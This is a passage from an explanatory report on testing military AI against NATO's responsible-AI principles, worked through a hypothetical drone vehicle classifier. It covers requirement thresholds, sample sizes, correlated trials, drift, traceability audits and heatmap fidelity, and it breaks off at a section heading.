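The people in the convoy know how a missed vehicle could harm them, but they may not know what a classifier can achieve. The developers know more about that but benefit from an easy threshold. In the process CDAO describes for large programmes, users set the operational requirements, a separate requirements owner turns these into functions, and the system's buyers write the performance specifications. For the drone, the convoy units could ask for half as many misses, the requirements owner could approve the 4% figure, and a test team outside the project could run the test. The developers would support the testers but not choose the footage.

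In a small team, however, one person may fill several of these roles, and NATO's self-assessments also let project teams judge their own work. It is a warning sign if a threshold changes after a failed test but the drone's use has not changed.

Someone may also have the power to remove the threshold. The Department of War's memorandum of January 2026 creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board answers to the same official who now oversees CDAO. It could presumably waive a project's own threshold, because no law sets a miss rate for a vehicle detector. The drone's requirement should state who can grant an exception and require that person to record the reason.

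The last step is to state what evidence would close the item. For the road check, this would be a test report, signed by the requirements owner, that gives the classifier's version number, the footage used, the number of vehicles and misses, and the calculation behind the result. A test plan would not be enough, because the team could then close the item before the drone had flown. A new camera, a wider envelope or a retrained classifier would reopen the item.

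The finished requirement could be:

> In daylight, over temperate terrain, with the fitted camera at 500 to 1,500 metres, the classifier shall miss at most 4% of vehicles that are on or within 200 metres of the road and in the camera's view for at least three seconds. An independent team shall show this with 95% confidence, using footage the developers have not seen.

Testing must show with 95% confidence that the classifier misses at most 4% of vehicles within the envelope. This gives evaluators a pass-or-fail test, which the principle alone did not provide.

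### One standard or 75 contexts

The 4% threshold applies to one use of the drone. Meerveld, a Dutch air force officer, and Lindelauf, a professor at the Netherlands Defence Academy, think that NATO's principles need a different interpretation in each military context. With colleagues, they developed the Military AI Responsibility Contextualization (MARC) framework, which they also present in the journal article *Operationalising responsible AI in the military domain* (2025). It sorts military operations in three ways:

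- by domain: land, sea, air, space or cyberspace
- by type of operation: offensive or defensive, each with or without physical force, or service and support
- by phase of conflict: peace, the "grey zone" between peace and war, or high-intensity warfare

This gives 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 contexts.

Meerveld and Lindelauf argue against a single standard, using examples such as transparency at sea and in space. An underwater vehicle looking for mines receives noisy signals and often has to act immediately, so its operators need to know at once how confident the system is. Satellites follow predictable orbits, and a decision about avoiding a collision usually takes hours or days, so operators have time to review the system's calculations in detail. A standard that required a full review before every decision would suit the satellite but make the underwater vehicle useless. They conclude that a principle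 such as transparency needs different tools and evidence in each case.

The limit on false alarms should depend on how the system is used. If an army uses a drone in a support operation, such as checking a road for a supply convoy, a false alarm merely delays the convoy. If it uses the same drone in an offensive operation to find targets for artillery, a false alarm could contribute to an attack on civilians, so the limit would need to be much stricter. A certificate for the road check shouldn't count as permission to use the drone for targeting.

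Still, these examples don't show that all 75 contexts need separate criteria, and many could probably share them. MARC also doesn't replace an operating envelope, because road checks over snow and over farmland could fall into the same context, although the classifier might work well over only one of them. The framework doesn't produce thresholds either. To set them, Meerveld and Lindelauf propose holding the structured discussions for each context and collecting the results in an online repository. They acknowledge that real missions often cross context boundaries, and suggest combining contexts when this happens.

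The main drawback of varying the criteria is that Allies would find it harder to compare their results. Suppose one Ally allows its drone to miss 4% of vehicles in daylight, while another allows 10% in any weather. Both drones pass, but a third Ally that wants to borrow one for a daylight road check can't tell from the certificates which is better, because the second drone might miss only 2% in daylight. Meerveld and Lindelauf warn that inconsistent use of the principles could reduce trust in AI systems among allied forces. Their solution could make this problem worse if each Ally set its own criteria for 75 contexts.

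A reasonable compromise would be for Allies to use the same measures but set their own thresholds. Every Ally could count missed vehicles in the same way and report the miss rate for each set of conditions, so the borrower could apply its own threshold. The process standard the Board was asked to write could require this without setting a required detection rate.

### The European Defence Agency's ten levels

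MARC covers where a criterion applies. The European Defence Agency's ten-step process is more useful for deciding when to set a criterion and when to recheck it. The process follows the technology readiness levels for machine learning that Lavin and Renard proposed in 2020, each of which ends with a review.

| Level | Main data | What the review examines |
|---|---|---|
| 0: First principles | None needed | The mathematics, novelty and military use of the idea |
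| 1: Goal-oriented research | A sample, which may be synthetic | The rigour of the first experiments |
| 2: Proof of principle | Public or simulated data | Whether the results support the research claims |
| 3: Systems development | Similar to level 2, with standard test sets | Software quality and version control |
| 4: Proof of concept | Real, representative data | Benefits in a real application, and limits |
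| 5: AI capability | Similar to level 4, on a larger scale | Final requirements and the choice of test scenarios |
| 6: Application | Extra data, including difficult cases | Code quality and technical product requirements |
| 7: Integration | A fixed "golden data set" | Test suites and the flow of data |
| 8: System ready | Automatic logs | All specifications, before the decision to deploy |
| 9: Monitoring | Logs from use | Performance over time |

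The European Defence Agency presents its work as "food for thought" from experts in industry, universities and defence ministries, so no country has to follow it. Like CDAO's toolkit, the process sets no pass marks, but it is more specific about data. The drone's developers could use simulated landscapes at level 2, but from level 4 they would need real footage.

The process also includes tests for cases where nobody has marked the right answer. At level 7, testers check that related inputs lead to related outputs. For instance, they could rotate an image of a road and see whether the classifier still flags the same vehicles. This would reveal some inconsistencies with little effort, but a classifier that missed a lorry in both images would pass.

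In the European process, developers start writing requirements at level 2 but finalise the product's requirements only at level 5, after trying the system on real data at level 4. By then the drone's team would know the classifier's approximate miss rate and could choose a threshold it was sure to meet. CDAO's toolkit has projects define requirements in their second stage, before the later assessment and testing. A project using the European process could avoid the problem by recording its threshold before the level 4 trials and explaining any later change.

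The European process is stricter about updates. If developers change any part of a system already in use, the changed version must go back to level 7 or earlier. A retrained vehicle classifier would therefore have to pass its integration tests again, however small the change. By contrast, the Department of War wants to deploy the general AI models it buys within 30 days of their public release.

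## Testing reliability

The drone's finished requirement allows the classifier to miss at most 4% of vehicles, to be shown with 95% confidence. The test team has to work out how many vehicles that takes. One missed lorry isn't enough to show that the classifier fails the requirement. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, a report on testing AI for driverless trains, Wiesbrock (2026) argues that developers can't fix a learned component's mistakes one at a time, and that some will always remain. Testers can only estimate how often the component fails, and for that they need enough trials to rule out luck, in conditions that resemble real use.

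### How many trials a test needs

In the simplest test, the classifier passes only if it finds every vehicle. If its true miss rate is p, the chance that it finds all of n independent vehicles is (1 − p)ⁿ. Let p be the largest miss rate allowed, and let a be one minus the confidence level, so that a is 0.05 at 95% confidence. The test is large enough when a classifier with miss rate p has at most that chance of passing:

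(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ a

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the sample size:

n ≥ ln(a) / ln(1 − p)

| Largest miss rate allowed | Vehicles needed at 95% confidence, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 4% | 74 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Cutting the maximum allowed failure rate to a tenth takes about ten times as many trials, so verifying very low failure rates by testing alone soon becomes impractical. Testing each use separately also increases the number of trials. If each of the 75 military contexts needed its own test for a maximum failure rate of 1%, the total would be 75 × 299 = 22,425 trials without failure.

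A test that allows no misses is hard on good classifiers. One that really misses only 2% of vehicles, half the permitted rate, would find all 74 with a probability of 0.98⁷⁴, or about 22%. It would therefore fail nearly four times out of five. Wiesbrock gives a standard formula for a test that limits both kinds of wrong verdict:

n ≥ (z₁√(p₁(1 − p₁)) + z₀√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is the largest miss rate allowed and p₁ is the rate the developers expect. The value of z₁ depends on the accepted risk of failing a classifier that performs as expected, and z₀ on the accepted risk of passing one whose miss rate is p₀. For a risk of 5%, z is 1.645. With p₀ = 0.04, p₁ = 0.02 and both risks at 5%, the team needs 764 vehicles, and the classifier may miss up to 21 of them. That is ten times as many vehicles as the simple test needs, but a classifier with a 2% miss rate would now pass about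 94% of the time.

The test plan must also set the number of attempts allowed. Suppose the developers may run the 74-vehicle test up to five times, with new vehicles each time, and stop when the classifier passes. A classifier that misses exactly 4% of vehicles then has about a 22% chance of passing, compared with about 5% in a single attempt.

Finally, the developers must not have seen the test footage, or the classifier could pass by memorizing those pictures. The US Department of Defense requires this in its manual on operational testing of AI (DoD, 2024). Developers and testers share one test set, but the testers keep a second set, with no pictures in common, that the developers never see. The manual covers classifiers like the drone's, but not yet generative AI.

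### When test results are correlated

These formulas assume that trials are independent, which is rarely true of video. Suppose the test team parks 100 vehicles along a road, flies the drone over them, and moves them before the next flight. For each vehicle, the team keeps the last frame in which it appears and records whether the classifier has flagged it by then. After 100 flights, the team has 10,000 frames, and the classifier has missed the vehicle in 300 of them (3%).

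If the frames were independent, the standard error of that figure would be √(0.03 × 0.97 / 10,000), or about 0.17 percentage points. The upper limit of the miss rate at 95% confidence would be 3% + 1.645 × 0.17, or about 3.3%, so the classifier would pass.

But the vehicles in one flight share the same haze, sun angle and camera focus. If glare hides one of them, it probably hides its neighbours too. Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*, the factor by which such correlation increases the variance of an estimate:

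design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

m is the number of frames per flight, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two frames from the same flight. ρ is 0 if a miss in one frame does not change the probability of a miss in the other, and 1 if all the frames in a flight always have the same result.

The formula comes from the variance of the number of misses in one flight. If each frame has variance σ², the m frames contribute mσ². Each frame is also correlated with the m − 1 others, which adds m(m − 1)ρσ². The sum is mσ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ), and the part in the outer brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of frames by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent frames that would be equally informative.

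| | Treated as independent | With correlation 0.3 within flights |
|---|---|---|
| Design effect | 1 | 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7 |
| Effective sample | 10,000 | 326 |
| Standard error | 0.17 points | 0.95 points |
| Upper limit at 95% confidence | 3.3% | 4.6% |
| Result against the 4% requirement | Pass | Fail |

The classifier may still be good enough, but the team hasn't shown it. Filming more vehicles on each flight would hardly help, because 200 per flight would raise the effective sample only from 326 to 329, and no number of vehicles could raise it above 100 / 0.3, or 333. Spreading the same 10,000 frames over more flights would help a great deal. With 500 flights of 20 vehicles each, the upper limit would be about 3.7%, and the classifier would pass.

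The team can estimate the correlation from its own results. If the misses were independent, nearly every flight would have seven or fewer. With a correlation of 0.3, most flights would have few or none, but a small number would have dozens. Those flights are worth studying because they probably share a condition the classifier can't handle.

*Bootstrapping* is another way to calculate the uncertainty. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026) recommends drawing 1,000 new samples at random from the original test results, allowing repeats, and calculating the score for each. The spread of those scores gives a range, such as 87% to 91%. For the drone, the team should draw whole flights, because drawing single frames would repeat the original error of treating them as independent.

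### Sampling the operating envelope

A large sample is no use if the tests were run under the wrong conditions. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, updated in January 2026, calls for evidence of how equipment performs under "operationally-representative conditions". The team has to decide what those conditions are for the drone and how often each occurs.

Wiesbrock's method starts with a structured list of everything that can appear in the operating envelope. Testers divide each feature into classes and estimate how often each class occurs. They also describe how features depend on each other, such as ground haze being more common in the morning. An algorithm then calculates how often each combination of classes occurs, and the testers draw their test cases in those proportions.

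Wiesbrock shows why the proportions matter with the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. In Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, the true accuracy is 90.7%, so both testers would report the wrong figure despite working carefully.

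The same arithmetic can correct a test whose mix of conditions didn't match normal use. Suppose the drone's classifier misses 2% of vehicles in the open and 20% of those under trees, and the team parked half its test vehicles under trees to get a good measurement there. The raw miss rate would be 11%. If flight logs show that only a tenth of vehicles are normally under trees, the corrected rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. Wiesbrock cautions that testers must also recalculate the statistical significance, because the correction gives some results more weight than others.

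Deciding how finely to divide the envelope is difficult. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing until every case in a class probably has the same failure rate. If shade affects the failure rate, "under trees" and "in the open" need to be separate classes. Wiesbrock admits that testers can hardly apply this rule systematically, but reports that in experiments even a rough model of how often combinations occur worked better than covering them evenly. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Three classes each for light, background, altitude and vehicle type make 81 combinations, and a separate 74-vehicle test for each would require 5,994 vehicles with no misses.

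Testers of conventional equipment can save effort by measuring performance at a few points and estimating it in between. In a guidebook on testing AI during development, DoD (2025) warns against relying on this method for machine learning. An aircraft's behaviour usually changes smoothly within its limits, and engineers know the exceptions, such as flight near the speed of sound. A learned component may fail under scattered conditions well within its limits, and no theory predicts which ones.

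Altitude is a good example. *TDBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI models that interpret images taken from above, simulates cameras at heights from 5 to 150 metres. Accuracy generally fell with height, but it peaked at 5 metres for bicycles and motorcycles, 10 metres for cars, and 15 metres for lorries and buses, probably because a low camera captures only part of a large vehicle. The drone flies much higher, so these specific heights don't apply to it, but its testers shouldn't assume that accuracy between 500 and 1,500 metres always falls between the results at those two altitudes. Testing at random altitudes within the range is safer.

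Random sampling measures average performance well but can easily overlook a rare, severe weakness. DoD's guidebook therefore recommends a separate search for the worst cases, in which each result determines the next test. If the classifier missed a grey van near a wall, the testers could try other walls, other grey vehicles and a lower sun. These misses mustn't go into the estimate of average performance, because the testers were looking for them.

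The team can also check the test set. DoD's manual suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data, and checking whether they contain the combinations of features found in real operations. For example, the drone's footage might include plenty of low sun and plenty of forest, but no forest in low sun.

### Weak conditions and affected groups

The corrected miss rate of 3.8% is within the 4% limit, but the rate would be much higher in an ambush, because an enemy who wanted to hide would park under trees, where the classifier misses 20% of vehicles. Flight logs record how often vehicles are under trees in normal traffic, and an enemy can change that proportion deliberately. A military requirement should therefore set a limit for each important condition as well as for the average.

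*Multi-temporal Adaptive Red-Green-Blue and Long-Wave Infrared Fusion* (2025) shows how large these differences can be in landmine detection from drones. It reports tests of detectors that combine ordinary colour images with heat images, carried out in January and May at three times of day. The score is mean average precision, which rewards a detector for finding objects and penalises false detections. A detection counts if the detector's box overlaps enough with the true one.

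| | Morning | Noon | Afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 47.6% | 46.7% | 50.8% |
| May | 36.1% | 29.3% | 35.4% |

The average of the six scores is 41%, well above the result for May at noon. A buyer who saw only the average could badly overestimate how the detectors would perform in late spring. The pattern also depended on the target. Noon was the worst time in January overall, but plastic anti-tank mines, the easiest type to detect, had their best score then, at 76.2%, compared with 51.2% in May at noon. The evaluation covered only two months and can't show how the detectors would perform in the rest of the year, so a certificate based on it should be limited to conditions like those tested.

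Testing all 81 of the drone's combinations separately would probably cost too much. The team could instead set separate limits for conditions that appear in its list of harms or that produced unusually many misses in the first flights. If the team chooses a condition because of bad results, it should measure the miss rate again on new footage, since the rate in the first flights may have been too high by chance.

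The same breakdown can provide evidence for the bias mitigation principle. NATO's strategy mentions bias based on traits such as gender and ethnicity. Wiesbrock describes an imaginary train that must detect people on the track and may miss at most one in 100 million. It misses light-skinned people at a hundredth of the permitted rate and dark-skinned people at twice the permitted rate. If the two groups are equally common, the average miss rate is almost exactly at the limit, even though the train is 200 times as likely to miss a dark-skinned person. Wiesbrock concludes that the system must meet the limit for each group separately.

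For a vehicle detector, the groups are mostly types of vehicle, but the errors can still affect some people more than others. If it often missed the three-wheeled vans common in one district, convoys would run into unexpected civilian traffic there more often, and the district's residents would face more of the danger. A team that already records the miss rate for each vehicle type could find this problem without extra flights, as long as the test included enough of those vans.

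### Safety, security and robustness

NATO's reliability principle groups "safety, security, and robustness" together, but one test can't measure all three. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, also treat them as separate dimensions of testing, along with differences in performance between groups. The table gives an example interpretation for the drone.

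| Quality | What to measure | Example requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Performance when the sensor degrades | With rain on the lens or a fifth of the video frames lost, the classifier shall miss at most 8% of vehicles |
| Security | Performance under deliberate manipulation | In one week, a team playing the enemy shall not find a disguise that makes the classifier miss more than 20% of vehicles |
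| Safety | Consequences of failure | Analysts using the system shall report at most 2% of occupied roads as clear |

According to DoD's guidebook, robustness has at least two meanings in engineering. Some engineers use the word to mean that small changes in the input don't affect the output, while others mean that even the worst performance is acceptable. The example requirement avoids this ambiguity by limiting the miss rate under specific kinds of damage.

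Testers can isolate the effect of a damaged or obscured image by comparing the same scenes with and without the damage or obstruction. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) used this design to test software that looks for drones in the sky. It generated artificial scenes in clear weather and reproduced them with bad weather, changing nothing else. Every kind of bad weather reduced performance, and missed drones increased much more than false detections. If the road-check classifier behaved similarly, rain would leave more vehicles unflagged without many more false alarms to alert analysts to the problem.

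The test should include the people who have to cope when a sensor fails. The European Defence Agency's *Use Cases for AI in Defence Annex* (2025) describes a network of radars, cameras and microphones in which some sensors stop working. Operators who are used to having all the sensors then have more work and need extra time to collect information elsewhere, which could increase casualties. The agency recommends training them with different combinations of failures. The drone's testers could use the same exercises to measure how many vehicles the analysts find when the classifier is unavailable.

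Security needs different evidence, because an enemy doesn't choose disguises at random. If 74 randomly chosen camouflage patterns all failed to fool the classifier, that would be little evidence that an expert's choice would fail too. The useful result is the highest miss rate that a skilled team could cause with a stated amount of time, money and knowledge. NATO's strategy supports this approach by calling for security audits that "stress-test" AI. DoD's manual also covers attacks made before a mission, such as planting misleading pictures in the training data, which a test using only camouflage nets would overlook.

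To assess safety, the team has to test the classifier and the analyst together, because the analyst may correct the classifier's mistakes or fail to notice them. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, point out that people may do worse with an algorithm that is 95% reliable than with one that is 90% reliable, if the first algorithm's errors are harder for them to correct. Suppose one classifier misses 5% of vehicles and analysts find a fifth of those, so that together they miss 4%. If another classifier misses 10% but leads analysts to keep watching, so that they find seven in ten of its misses, together they miss only 3%.

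Trials with people have to be small, and Helmer and colleagues expect tens of participants at best. If 20 analysts each look for 50 vehicles, the trial produces 1,000 results, but each analyst's results are correlated because some analysts are more careful than others. With a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 5.9, so the 1,000 results give about as much information as 169 independent ones. Adding analysts would give more information than running longer sessions with the same ones.

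### Retesting after a change

NATO's principle requires testing across an application's "entire life cycle", so a single successful test isn't enough. Retraining can make the classifier worse at something it used to do well, and even training twice on the same data can produce different classifiers, according to DoD's manual. The team therefore can't retest only what the developers were trying to improve.

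The team can do much of the retest with little effort by running a new classifier on stored footage. How much of that footage is still useful depends on the change.

| Change | Stored footage | New flights |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained classifier, same camera | Run all of it | Conditions the retraining was meant to improve |
| Classifier compressed to fit a smaller onboard computer | Run all of it on that computer | A sample, to check the whole system |
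| New camera | No longer representative | The full test |
| Dusk added to the envelope | Valid for daylight only | All important conditions at dusk |
| New enemy camouflage | Valid for older disguises only | Vehicles with the new camouflage |

A new camera requires the most retesting because it affects every picture the classifier receives. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) shows a useful way to measure the effect. It uses five collections of heat images, recorded with different cameras and in different conditions, and tests each detector on the collection it was trained on and on the other four. The drone's team could do this on a smaller scale by flying the old and new cameras together over the same vehicles, so that any difference in the miss rate would come from the cameras rather than the weather or the vehicles.

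Stored footage also becomes less useful as a test with repeated use. Even if the developers never see it, they learn something each time a version passes or fails, and could gradually adapt the classifier to that test. DoD's manual requires testers to plan to expand the hidden test set over time, which reduces this problem and lets them add new conditions.

In war there may be no time for a full retest. The European Defence Agency gives the example of an enemy that covers its anti-aircraft missile batteries with vegetation overnight, so that an aircraft's AI no longer detects them and the developers retrain it before the next day's mission. The agency thinks repeating the whole qualification process could take too long, and wants certification authorities to help design a faster one that balances safety against the needs of the mission.

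Simple statistics can at least show how uncertain the result of a hurried test is. Suppose the drone's team faces the same problem and has time to film only ten vehicles with the new camouflage. If the retrained classifier finds all ten, the upper limit of its miss rate at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. That is far above the required 4%, but the old classifier may have found only two of the ten. A commander could reasonably approve the new version for one mission if it still performs well on the stored footage, and require a full test afterwards.

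### Detecting drift in use

The classifier's performance can also decline even if nobody changes it. For example, farmers may harvest the fields, or drivers may switch to a type of vehicle that was rare in the training pictures. This gradual mismatch between the tested conditions and the real ones is called *drift*. DoD's manual requires test organisations to "enable timely detection of data drift" and project managers to define what will trigger new tests, but it doesn't specify a method.

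One method is to compare recent video with the test footage, for instance by brightness or the share of forest in the picture. The team doesn't need to know where the vehicles were, so it can do this after every flight. But some changes don't make the classifier worse, and a new kind of camouflage could cause many misses while barely changing the picture as a whole.

Checking the classifier's results is more direct but slower. Suppose ground patrols record 100 vehicles a month that the drone has also flown over, and the classifier normally misses 3% of them. The team could order a retest whenever it misses seven or more in a month. If its performance hasn't changed, this would happen by chance in about 3% of months. If the true miss rate had risen to 8%, the team would have about a 70% chance of noticing within one month and about a 91% chance within two. A lower trigger would detect the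 decline sooner but cause more unnecessary retests. The count also leaves out any vehicle hidden well enough to fool both the drone and the patrol.

Because monitoring can miss a decline, test results should also have an expiry date. Richard and colleagues recommend defined expiry conditions for AI agents, which can change as they accumulate memories, even without an official update. The drone's classifier has no such memory, but its surroundings change, so a similar rule makes sense. Its daylight results could expire after a year, or earlier if the army moves to a new region. DoD's guidebook adds that testers should keep a system's full reliability history, because machine learning errors don't follow the predictable failure rates of parts that wear out. With that history, a reviewer could tell whether a 3.5% miss rate is normal for the classifier or part of a steady decline.

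## Testing explainability and traceability

The two halves of NATO's explainability and traceability principle need separate tests, because a project could keep complete records of a classifier that nobody understands. Traceability requires records that let a reviewer tell which version of the classifier produced each result. Without them, the classifier's reliability history is not useful. An auditor can check these records without understanding how the classifier works. Explainability is harder to test because researchers have not agreed on a single measure of it.

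### Records and the reconstruction audit

To trace one of the drone's outputs, an auditor would need several kinds of record. This list and the tests below are illustrative.

| Record | For the drone | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources and versions | Where each training picture came from and who marked it | Did the training pictures include vehicles under trees? |
| Training run | Code, settings and date | Did a changed setting cause the new misses? |
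| Model identity | A digital fingerprint of the trained classifier's file | Which version was flying that day? |
| Test results | Footage, vehicles and misses for each version | Had that version passed? |
| Inputs and outputs | Video, and the classifier's score for each image | Did the classifier nearly flag the lorry? |
| Operator actions | What the screen showed, and each click with its time | Did the analyst see the flag? |

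In a white paper, HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB describe how software could record what an operator saw and did. In one scenario, a submarine officer has to confirm each step with a click, and the software logs the click along with the information it displayed. In another, an officer guards a military camp. When a vehicle turns towards the camp, its picture blinks red until the officer clicks on it, and the white paper treats the logged click as a record that the officer was aware of the change. The click doesn't establish that, because a busy officer might click just to stop the blinking. Logging the time between the warning and the click would at least expose clicks that came too fast for the officer to have read the warning.

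Each record may look complete while the links between them are broken. For example, the archive may hold every version of the classifier but not show which one a particular drone carried. A reconstruction audit tests the links:

1. From the flight schedule, an auditor picks 59 flights at random and one random moment in each.
2. Someone who did not build the archive uses it to find the video and the classifier version for each moment.
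3. That person reruns the classifier and must get the same result, with a score within a small tolerance, since different processors round numbers differently.
4. The same person traces the version back to its training run, data and tests, and finds what the analyst saw and did.
5. A missing link at any step counts as a failure.

If the team rebuilds all 59 outputs drawn, the sample-size rule for tests without failures gives 95% confidence that the team can rebuild at least 95% of all outputs, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

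The auditor samples flights from the flight schedule rather than the software's log, because the log may omit some flights. The auditor also picks moments at random, most of which will contain no flag, to check that the archive keeps unflagged images. Investigators would need those images after an ambush if the classifier had missed a vehicle. The team has to keep the trained classifier file as well, because retraining might not reproduce the same classifier.

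A project could pass with up to 5% of its outputs untraceable, and the missing records may be the ones that matter most, because a drone's video can be lost when it crashes. The requirement should therefore also cover every flight that ended in an incident, or require the drone to transmit its records during flight.

### Does the explanation reflect the classifier?

The usual way to explain an image classifier's result is a *heatmap* of the regions that influenced it, like the one that revealed the harpoon in the submarine scenario. One method, occlusion, covers one patch of the picture at a time and records how far the classifier's score falls. Others, such as Grad-CAM, compute the heatmap from the network's internal values.

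Researchers judge explanations mainly by their *fidelity* and *usefulness*. Fidelity, also called faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. Usefulness is whether it helps people predict the model's output or catch its errors. A heatmap might correctly show that a classifier relied on a lorry's shadow, yet not help the analyst decide whether to trust the result.

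The best-known fidelity checks are in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer, and redrew the heatmaps. A fully randomised network has lost everything it learned, so a heatmap that barely changes can't be showing what the trained network learned. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed this test, while plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed. With two other methods, a bird's outline stayed visible after much of the network was randomised, although the maps no longer agreed with the originals on which pixels counted for or against the result.

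Adebayo and colleagues compared the failed maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and needs no training. People find such maps convincing because a map that traces the outline of a lorry looks right to an analyst, even if it has nothing to do with why the classifier flagged the lorry.

Passing this check is only a minimum. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, set a harder one for software that detects AI-generated photographs in online shop reviews. Deleting the region that a map highlights must lower the detector's score more than deleting a region chosen without consulting the detector. No version of Grad-CAM showed an advantage over random maps, although Grad-CAM had passed the 2018 check on other networks. The drone's team could adapt the rule as follows:

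1. Take one correct flag from each of 100 test flights and make its heatmap.
2. Replace the most highlighted tenth of the picture with ordinary ground from the same video, and record how far the classifier's score falls.
3. Repeat this with three controls of the same size: a random region, the centre of the picture, and its strongest edges.
4. For each flag, subtract the fall for the best control from the fall for the heatmap.
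5. Pass the heatmap if the average difference is above zero with 95% confidence.

Suppose the average difference across 100 flights is 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.40. The standard error is 0.40 / √100 = 0.04, and the lower limit is 0.08 − 1.645 × 0.04, or about 0.014, so the heatmap passes. With the same average and standard deviation from 50 flights, the lower limit would be about −0.013 and the heatmap would fail.

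The centre control matters especially for this drone because its follow mode keeps the vehicle near the middle of the picture. A heatmap that always coloured the middle would look accurate without using the classifier.

The filling in step 2 matters because an artificial patch can change a classifier's output in unexpected ways. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, studied explanations for aerial and satellite images and give the example of a network that classified a picture as farmland with 90% confidence. Covering part of the farmland with a black rectangle raised the confidence to 99%. They add that black, or zero, has no physical meaning in a heat image. A patch can cover a vehicle more completely than a field, which is much larger, but a black square would still look unlike anything in the classifier's training pictures.

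The result also applies only to the version tested. Kuturin and colleagues compared 17 maps with a random control on their final detector, and 12 beat the control on edited photographs. None beat it on an earlier version of the detector, which called nearly every edited photograph real. A retrained vehicle classifier would therefore need a new fidelity test. Kuturin and colleagues also caution that a map can pass their test without being a faithful explanation.

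### When fidelity measures disagree

Changing the fidelity measure can reverse the ranking of two explanations. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove this for three common measures in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. One of them, sufficiency, tests whether the model's score stays about the same when only the highlighted part of the input is kept. Another, comprehensiveness, tests whether the score falls when that part is deleted.

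Suppose one heatmap highlights a lorry's cab and another highlights its shadow, and the classifier gives these scores:

| What the classifier can see | Score |
|---|---|
| Cab, cargo bed and shadow | 0.9 |
| Cab only | 0.5 |
| Shadow only | 0.1 |
| Everything except the cab | 0.8 |
| Everything except the shadow | 0.5 |

Keeping only the cab lowers the classifier's score by 0.4 points, while keeping only the shadow lowers it by 0.8, so the cab is the better explanation by sufficiency. But deleting the cab lowers the score by only 0.1, while deleting the shadow lowers it by 0.4, so the shadow is better by comprehensiveness. Both calculations are correct. The cab is stronger evidence on its own, but deleting it has little effect because the cargo bed and shadow are nearly as convincing.

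Shanklin and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to justify the choice of measure based on the setting, including what the explanation implies about the model. An analyst who sees a highlighted shadow will probably think there would have been no flag without it. Deletion tests whether that is true, so it suits the drone. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several measures and reporting where they disagree. That is sensible for research, but a pass-or-fail requirement also has to state which measure determines the result. It should also fix the size of the deleted region and what replaces it, or a team could try different settings until its heatmap passed.

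### Does the explanation help anyone?

One way to measure usefulness is *simulatability*, which is how well people can predict a model's output. *ConSim* (2025) describes the usual procedure. Participants learn about the task, study examples with the model's outputs, and then predict its outputs on new examples. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) specifies that a prediction counts as correct if it matches the model's output, even when the model is wrong. An analyst who correctly predicted that the classifier would mistake a shed for a van would score a point. Language models could take the test more cheaply than analysts, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that they can make predictions without using the explanation.

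Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used such a test in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* to find out how much fidelity matters to people. They asked 200 participants to predict how a simulated AI would classify wavy curves. A heatmap marked the part of the curve that determined the answer, but the researchers moved some heatmaps partly off target.

| Overlap between the heatmap and the true region | Correct predictions (chance is 50%) |
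|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

The heatmaps were nearly useless at 70% overlap, even though they were still partly correct. Many participants who had perfect heatmaps also did little better than chance. The curves were artificial so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew, whereas an analyst can often recognise a lorry without help.

For the road check, the more important question is whether explanations help analysts to catch errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the term *appropriate reliance* for the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. The drone's team could test it like this:

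1. Divide 40 analysts at random into two groups. Both see the classifier's flags, but only one sees heatmaps.
2. Show each analyst 60 flagged clips, 20 of which are false alarms.
3. Allow ten seconds per clip, starting when the flag appears, to accept or reject the flag.
4. Count the correct flags accepted and the false alarms rejected separately.
5. Pass the heatmaps if they increase the rejection of false alarms, with 95% confidence, and reduce the acceptance of correct flags by no more than five percentage points.

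In each group, 20 analysts judge 20 false alarms each, giving 400 judgments. If answers from the same analyst have a correlation of 0.1, as in the earlier safety trial, the design effect is 2.9 and the effective sample is about 138 per group. If analysts reject 40% of false alarms without heatmaps and 50% with them, the standard error of the difference is √((0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 138), or about 6 points. The increase must exceed 1.645 standard errors, or 9.8 points, so a 10-point improvement would only just pass.

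This trial covers only false alarms. When the classifier misses a vehicle, it produces no flag and therefore no heatmap, so heatmaps can't prevent the harm that matters most to the convoy.

### What experiments with people have found

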